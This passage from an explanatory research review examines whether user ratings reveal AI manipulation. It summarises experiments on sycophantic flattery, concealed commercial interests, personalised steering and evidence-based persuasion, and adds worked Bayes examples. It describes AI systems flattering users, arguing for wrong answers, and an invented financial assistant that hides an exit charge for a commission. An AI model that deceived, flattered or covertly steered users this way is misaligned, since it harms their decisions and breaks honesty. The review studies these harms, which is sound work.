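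If this is right, a developer guided by users' ratings would avoid raising or lowering the level of flattery, even though lowering it might make the assistant more accurate. However, the studies used different models and tasks, and nobody has yet tested the whole range of flattery on questions with known answers while also measuring what users end up believing.

### When approval follows accuracy

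*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy and approval in the same people. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, all with known answers, then discussed five of them with an AI. On the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's answer and was right about half the time.

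In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, they didn't. At the end of each, they rated how likely they would be to follow the AI's advice in a real situation (its reliability) and how often it had been wrong, both from 1 to 7:

| AI's record on the first four questions | Accepted its answer on the fifth | Reliability | How often wrong |
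|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback: always right | 95% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| With feedback: right half the time | 80% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| With feedback: always wrong | 61% | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| No feedback: always right | 90% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| No feedback: right half the time | 88% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| No feedback: always wrong | 89% | 3.9 | 4.0 |

With feedback, participants gave the AI that was always wrong a much lower reliability rating. Without feedback, the reliability ratings did not differ significantly, and participants accepted the last answer from an AI that had given four wrong answers as readily as from one that had given four right answers. They did think the AI with the perfect record had been wrong less often than the other two, but this had no detectable effect on whether they followed its advice.

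The two experiments took place at different times, so the researchers ran a third with 420 people and assigned feedback at random. This time, the AI always argued for the wrong answer on the last question, which the participant had already answered correctly with great confidence. With feedback, an AI that had always been right until then talked 67% of people out of their correct answer, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference.

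Feedback made people's approval match the AI's record, but the AI with the better record then did more damage when it was wrong. Approval that tracks past accuracy helps someone choose between assistants, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular answer is true. A person who has good reason to trust an assistant may also check its next answer less carefully.

In a fourth experiment, also with feedback, participants rated an AI with a perfect record as more reliable than one that had been right half the time (5.4 against 4.3). They didn't rate human advisers with better records as more reliable, although they noticed that those advisers had been wrong less often. One possible reason is that the humans explained correct answers badly. Human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the truth, compared with about 5% for the AI.

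#### What people already know

Knowing something about the subject also helps, but it mainly helps people who are already right. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which the AI's record couldn't explain the result. The AI was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, by about 1 percentage point among participants who were 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

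Nearly all of this came from participants whose first answer was correct. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the predicted chance that the AI would change their minds fell from 82% to 60%. For those whose first answer was wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. Costello and colleagues had deliberately recruited people who were unsure about their conspiracy theory, the group that existing knowledge protects least. These figures concern people's beliefs, though, and someone who rejects an AI's answer may still enjoy talking to it.

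#### Whether an answer exists and whether people learn it

Approval seems to follow accuracy when people learn the correct answer before they give their rating, not whenever a question is factual. Every question that Jones and colleagues asked had a correct answer, and so did most of the conspiracy theories. Yet without feedback, people's ratings barely followed accuracy in the Jones study and favoured the misleading AI in the conspiracy study. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, satisfaction with the two chatbots likewise differed only after buyers had found out whether the product met their requirement.

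Personal conflicts are harder because there may never be a clear answer to learn. Financial advice falls in between, since the saver did find out about the exit charge, but only after a year and from a single decision. The participants who received feedback got it four times within minutes. Even so, 61% accepted the fifth answer from an AI that had been wrong all four times. They had little confidence in their own answers to the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance.

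A company collecting ratings could use this result by including some questions with known answers and showing users how the assistant did on them before asking what they think of it.

People who get feedback on an AI's accuracy still don't learn why it was wrong, which they need to know to endorse its influence. Participants who had seen the AI fail four times knew that it was unreliable, but they rated two explanations about equally likely. On average, they gave 5.7 out of 7 to honest errors and 5.9 to the true explanation, that the AI had been instructed to argue for wrong answers.

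## What the pattern of disagreement reveals about the influence

Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues couldn't tell why the AI had misled them, but a researcher using several measures might be able to. If flattery and a concealed interest influence people in different ways, they should also make the measures disagree in different ways.

### Six kinds of influence and their expected results

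The table below gives hypothesized results for six kinds of influence. None of the studies described so far took all five measures of the same conversation. The assumptions are that the debriefing reveals the assistant's aims and methods but not whether its claims were true, that the outsiders know as much as the debriefed person, and that enough time passes for consequences to appear.

| Influence | Immediate rating | Debrief rating | Delayed judgement | Third-party verdict | Accuracy measure |
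|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound evidence | High, or lower if the evidence is unwelcome | Unchanged | Unchanged or higher | Favourable | High |
| Concealed interest | High | Falls | Stays lower if the person remembers the interest | Unfavourable | High or low |
| Flattery | High | Falls for the assistant, less for the belief | Falls if other people contradict the praise | Unfavourable | Low if the person was wrong to begin with |
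| Momentary pressure | Mixed or low | Unchanged | Falls once the pressure has passed | Unfavourable | High or low |
| False belief never recognised as false | High | High | High | Favourable, unless the outsiders check the facts | Low |
| Steering that leaves ratings unchanged | Same as without the steering | Falls slightly, if at all | Unchanged | Divided | No verdict if the options are about equally good |

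Carroll and colleagues describe four axes of manipulation that help explain these expectations: whether the AI system has an incentive to influence people, whether it reliably acts on that incentive (intent), how covert the influence is, and whether it does harm. A debriefing reveals what was hidden, so it should change people's ratings mainly when the influence was covert. Accuracy measures and delayed judgements can detect some kinds of harm, but none of the five measures directly detects incentive or intent.

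Suppose the assistant gives the saver sound evidence about the exit charge, and she leaves her money where it is. A debriefing gives her no reason to doubt the evidence, and later events confirm it. Her immediate rating may still be low, because people don't always enjoy being corrected. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, for example, participants found the AI less collaborative when it argued against their theory.

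**Concealed interest.** The advice persuades people partly because they think it is impartial. When they learn about the concealed interest, they lose that reason to trust the advice, so their ratings should fall. The advice may or may not be accurate, since an AI system with an incentive to mislead may not act on it, and the product that earns the company the most may also suit the customer.

Flattery improves a person's opinion of the assistant and of her own judgement. Once she learns that the praise was a tactic, she should think less of the assistant. She may still keep her belief, because she will often have held it before the conversation for her own reasons. Flattery also doesn't make a correct belief wrong.

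People can feel momentary pressure, such as guilt or urgency, while an AI is applying it, so they learn little from a debriefing. The pressure affects their choice only while the feeling lasts, so the expected sign of it is regret afterwards.

**A false belief never recognised as false.** A false belief feels the same as a true one to the person who holds it, so only a check of the facts will expose it. Her delayed judgement is high by definition, because the case would not belong in this category if she had discovered the error, so a stable delayed judgement can't count as a successful prediction.

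**Steering that leaves ratings unchanged.** This also describes a result rather than a cause. One possible cause is that the assistant picks arguments that fit the person's circumstances, which gives her no particular reason to think better or worse of it. If her options are about equally good, she will have little to regret. Some outsiders might see helpful tailoring and others exploitation. Researchers can detect the steering only if they can observe the choices of a comparison group.

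### Changed rankings, stable ratings

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found influence of this last kind. They asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. The data came from real companies, chosen so that people could reasonably prefer any of them. Participants then talked for up to ten minutes with GPT-5.4, which argued for its own ranking. Afterward, participants ranked the companies again.

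The researchers assigned the AI's ranking in advance, using each of the six possible orders equally often. They also varied two kinds of personalisation independently:

- **Style:** the AI matched its tone, punctuation and length of reply to the participant's personality.
- **Context:** the AI tied its arguments to the participant's job, income, household, age, location and values.

The AI used the same evidence and the same sequence of arguments in every version. Style had no reliable effect on rankings or ratings, but context did affect rankings:

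| Measure | Without personal context | With personal context |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Movement towards the AI's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| AI's advice was right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Quality of its responses (1 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.86 |
| Trust in its performance (0 to 7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Likeability (1 to 5) | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Felt influenced by it (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |

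Movement is how much the distance between the participant's ranking and the AI's decreased. The researchers calculated distance by adding up how many places each company was from its position in the AI's ranking. If a participant's order was B, A, C and the AI's was A, B, C, two companies were each one place out, so the distance was 2. The maximum distance was 4.

The differences in ranking changes and in feeling influenced were statistically significant, but those in the other ratings were not. The AI argued for each of the six orders equally often, whatever the participant's circumstances, so the personal arguments can't have worked by identifying the ranking that suited each person best. The AI could apparently use the same life story to support any order.

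Participants whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's moved most towards it, partly because they had more room to move. They also judged its advice less right (*r* = −0.23). A researcher who used that judgement to identify the people the AI influenced most would have tended to pick the wrong ones.

#### How stable the ratings were

Each participant rated the AI only once, after the conversation, so "stable" here means that two groups gave similar ratings. In a test added after collecting the data, Rahman and colleagues ruled out a difference of 0.4 standard deviations or more for six of the seven evaluations. Smaller differences remain possible. The test was inconclusive for the seventh, likeability, which was slightly lower with personal context.

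The change in decisions also depended on how the researchers measured it. Participants rated their likelihood of investing in each company from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The gap between the AI's favourite company and its least favourite moved in the AI's favour by 27.6 points with personal context and 27.4 without, so the context made almost no difference. Some of the extra changes in ranking may have come from people who were nearly indifferent between two companies and swapped them after a small change of mind.

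The influence did show up on one measure. Participants with personal context more often felt that the AI had affected their decision. Acquiescence bias can't easily explain the difference, because it would probably have raised the answers in both groups. It therefore seems worth asking people whether the AI affected their decision, even though a yes doesn't show whether they mind.

Participants made hypothetical choices, and the researchers measured everything straight after the conversation. The researchers then told participants that the AI's ranking had been assigned beforehand and offered to withdraw their data, but didn't collect ratings again. The results we expect from measuring this kind of steering after a debrief or a delay are still guesses.

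#### Three signatures of influence

Rahman and colleagues contrast their result with two earlier studies and describe "different signatures of AI influence". In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery, people became surer that they were right, and they also preferred the AI that told them so and rated it more highly.

The other comparison is *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), in which 360 people each talked with one of eight chatbots about giving to charity. Pessimistic chatbots lowered people's mood and seemed less trustworthy and competent, yet people who talked to them tended to donate more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that donating offered a way to relieve the bad feeling. If so, this is the closest evidence available on momentary pressure, although a pessimistic chatbot is milder than one that makes a person feel guilty. The reported results cover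 mood, perceptions and donations, but not whether anyone regretted giving.

The charity study only weakly supports a separate signature. Genç and colleagues report that the chatbots' overall personalities did not affect donation decisions, and Rahman and colleagues describe the result that way earlier in their paper. The three studies also differ in more than the kind of influence. People discussing their own quarrel have more reason to warm to an AI that takes their side than people comparing unnamed drug companies do. To show that the signatures come from the kind of influence, a researcher would need to test flattery, pressure and personal context on the same decision.

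### Checking the table against earlier results

Several results already described bear on the table, though some of them fit for uninteresting reasons.

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, found that conversations with distorted actions, which users often regretted, had a thumbs-up rate well below the baseline, while those with distorted beliefs, which most users kept, had a rate above it. This fits the expectation that people continue to approve of influence that leaves them with a false belief they don't recognise. But the contrast was partly built in for actions, because regret was one of the signs of a distorted action. The actions also aren't a good example of momentary pressure, since users had mostly asked for the messages they later regretted sending.

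The results for concealed interests are less encouraging. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points after the debriefing, whether or not a warning and labels had disclosed the chatbot's persuasion. The drop therefore doesn't distinguish hidden from disclosed persuasion. Most of the warned buyers had noticed no steering, which could reconcile the result with the hypothesis. But the hypothesis would then be harder to test, because a researcher would have to know what each person had noticed before predicting the result.

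Whether a false belief survives a debriefing depends on what the debriefing says. One of Costello and colleagues' participants was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o argued for the theory, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. If the researchers had revealed only that the AI was instructed to persuade, the belief might well have survived. A table of patterns is therefore of little use unless researchers record exactly what they told people.

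People give flattery higher approval. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the AI that took their side in the imagined conflicts, even though the Reddit forum had judged against them. In the Claude study, conversations with the potential to distort beliefs, most often through flattering validation, also received more approval than the baseline. The patterns were consistent across topics, so the difference is unlikely to arise just because people rate relationship advice more generously than coding help.

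### How much a drop in approval proves

Even if approval usually drops when people learn about a concealed interest, as hypothesized, a researcher can't infer a concealed interest from a drop alone, because approval also drops in some cases when the adviser is honest. People may dislike the adviser's manner, for example, or learn that the advice was mistaken.

Take these invented rates. Approval drops in 60% of cases with a concealed interest and in 20% of honest cases, and 10% of all cases involve a concealed interest. Among 1,000 conversations:

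| | Approval drops | Approval doesn't drop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed interest | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Honest | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Of the 240 conversations with a drop, 60 involve a concealed interest. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

P(concealed | drop) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

The drop is three times as common in concealed cases as in honest ones, but honest cases outnumber concealed ones nine to one, so three quarters of the drops are false alarms. The absence of a drop is even less informative, since it only halves the odds of a concealed interest, lowering the probability from 10% to about 5%.

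The ratio between the two rates determines how much a drop in approval changes the odds of concealment. Here the ratio is 60 to 20, so a drop triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. In the book experiment, approval fell by nearly the same amount whether or not the persuasion was disclosed, which suggests a ratio close to 1. If the ratio were exactly 1, a drop would not change the odds.

The answer also depends heavily on how common concealed interests are. In an experiment where half the assistants have a hidden aim, the same drop would indicate a 75% chance of concealment. If only 1% of ordinary conversations involve a hidden aim, the chance is about 3%. A pattern that detects concealment well in the laboratory could therefore produce mostly false accusations when a company applies it to its users' conversations.

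Flattery may be different because it is probably much more common. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts whose writers the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models affirmed the writer's actions 51% of the time. With a base rate that high, even weak evidence could make flattery the likely explanation.

#### When a second measure adds nothing

Combining several measures should improve the diagnosis, but only if each one adds information. Suppose a debriefing also reveals factual errors, and the assistant's advice is wrong in 50% of concealed-interest cases and 10% of honest ones.

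If wrong advice and a drop in approval were independent within each kind of case, they would occur together in 30% of concealed cases (0.6 × 0.5) and 2% of honest ones (0.2 × 0.1). A researcher who saw both would put the probability of a concealed interest at 62.5%.

But people often withdraw their approval because the advice was wrong. Suppose approval drops in every honest case where the advice was wrong. The two then occur together in 10% of honest cases, not 2%. If the figure for concealed cases is still 30%, the probability is

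(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.03 / 0.12 = 25%

This is the same as the probability from the drop alone. The low accuracy score adds no further evidence of concealment, because in honest cases it was the reason for the drop.

### One pattern, several causes

Even perfect measures of endorsement can't distinguish some of its causes. Sound evidence and a false belief that the person hasn't recognised as false both lead to high ratings at first, after a debriefing and a year later, and outsiders who don't check the facts will approve of both. The only way to tell them apart is to check whether the belief is accurate. If the saver comes to believe that funds will beat inflation over the next ten years, nobody can yet say whether she has been given sound evidence or a false belief.

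One conversation can also involve several kinds of influence. The saver's debrief rating was 70, so learning about the commission and the flattery seems not to have bothered her much. Her approval fell to 35 after she encountered the exit charge, and the fund met only one of her needs. Someone comparing her scores with the table would probably conclude that she had held a false belief and eventually discovered the error, and would rule out a concealed interest because her debrief rating was high.

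Yet the assistant did have a concealed interest, the commission, which may be why it never mentioned the charge. If so, it misled her for the sake of the commission, by leaving her with a false belief. Her scores are better evidence of how it misled her than of why, so a regulator looking for hidden commissions would learn more from the company's contracts than from its customers' ratings.

She also changed her mind partly because she wanted a house deposit. The table describes what an influence does when everything else stays the same, which rarely happens over a year of someone's life.

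### Removing one ingredient at a time

A researcher can check a diagnosis without relying on ratings by removing the suspected cause and seeing whether the influence weakens (an ablation study). If flattery is the cause, an assistant that uses the same arguments without the compliments should change fewer minds.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, did this with conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI that argued against it, and rated it again. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the researchers compared the standard conversation with versions that each changed one feature:

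| Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Participants learn beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI has instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence was detectably weaker than the standard conversation. In a second experiment with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. Allowing for initial belief and the control group, the researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the full conversation's effect, so most of the influence didn't require a conversation.

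Given these results, evidence is the most likely main cause of the influence. Participants who had become less confident in their theory mostly cited facts and logic when explaining why. The influence didn't depend much on concealing the AI's purpose, because it largely survived when participants knew the purpose beforehand. It also didn't seem to depend on warmth. When the AI was told to inform or to be brief, it did much less to build rapport, by more than a standard deviation in both cases, but belief fell at least as much.

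The same test gave a different result in the policy experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, where showing people the campaign chatbot's instructions cut its effect roughly in half. The campaign chatbot may have relied more on concealment, but the difference could also come from how much people were told. Its instructions revealed the position it would take and that it had been told to hide its goal, whereas the conspiracy participants learned only that the AI would try to change their minds. Researchers would have to disclose equally detailed information about both kinds of influence to compare them properly.

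#### What an ablation can miss

The conspiracy study could reliably detect only large differences. In the first experiment, a version had to lose more than half of the standard effect, about 6 or 7 points, before the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting the loss. They would probably have missed an ingredient responsible for a fifth of the influence.

Removing an ingredient can also change other things. Without evidence, the AI turned to stories, analogies and appeals to empathy. Its specific factual claims fell from about 13 per conversation to fewer than one, but it also lost its sources and precision. Costello, Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that "facts" here means several related features. Rahman and colleagues have a similar problem, because their personal context combined income, job, values and several other details. They suggest further studies to separate these.

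An ablation study should measure people's approval as well as the change in their beliefs, since the two can have different causes. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that brief conversations with flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. A one-sided selection of facts caused this, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. Participants also considered the flattering chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. If a developer removed the validation, people would presumably enjoy the chatbot less, but their attitudes might become just as extreme. The developer could then mistake the lower ratings for evidence that the influence was gone.

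Cheng and colleagues found something similar when they varied the tone of the AI's replies. How far participants felt in the right depended on whether the reply took their side, with no detectable difference between a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one.

In the saver's case, researchers could recruit similar savers and give each group a different version of the assistant. These results are invented:

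| Version of the assistant | Moved their money to the fund |
|---|---|
| Original | 60% |
| Without the compliments | 60% |
| With the commission disclosed | 50% |
| With the exit charge disclosed | 20% |

The missing information about the exit charge accounted for most of the effect, and the hidden commission mattered less. The compliments seem to have had no effect, but they and the warning about inflation may each have been enough to make savers trust the assistant. In that case, removing either one would change nothing, while removing both might cut the figure sharply. Costello, Pennycook and Rand note that they didn't test their ingredients in combination either.

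Testing every combination solves this, but the number of versions grows quickly. Four ingredients require 16 versions of the assistant, whereas removing one ingredient at a time requires only five, including the original. Even then, the results are averages. They might show that leaving out the exit charge persuaded two in five savers, but not whether it persuaded this particular saver.
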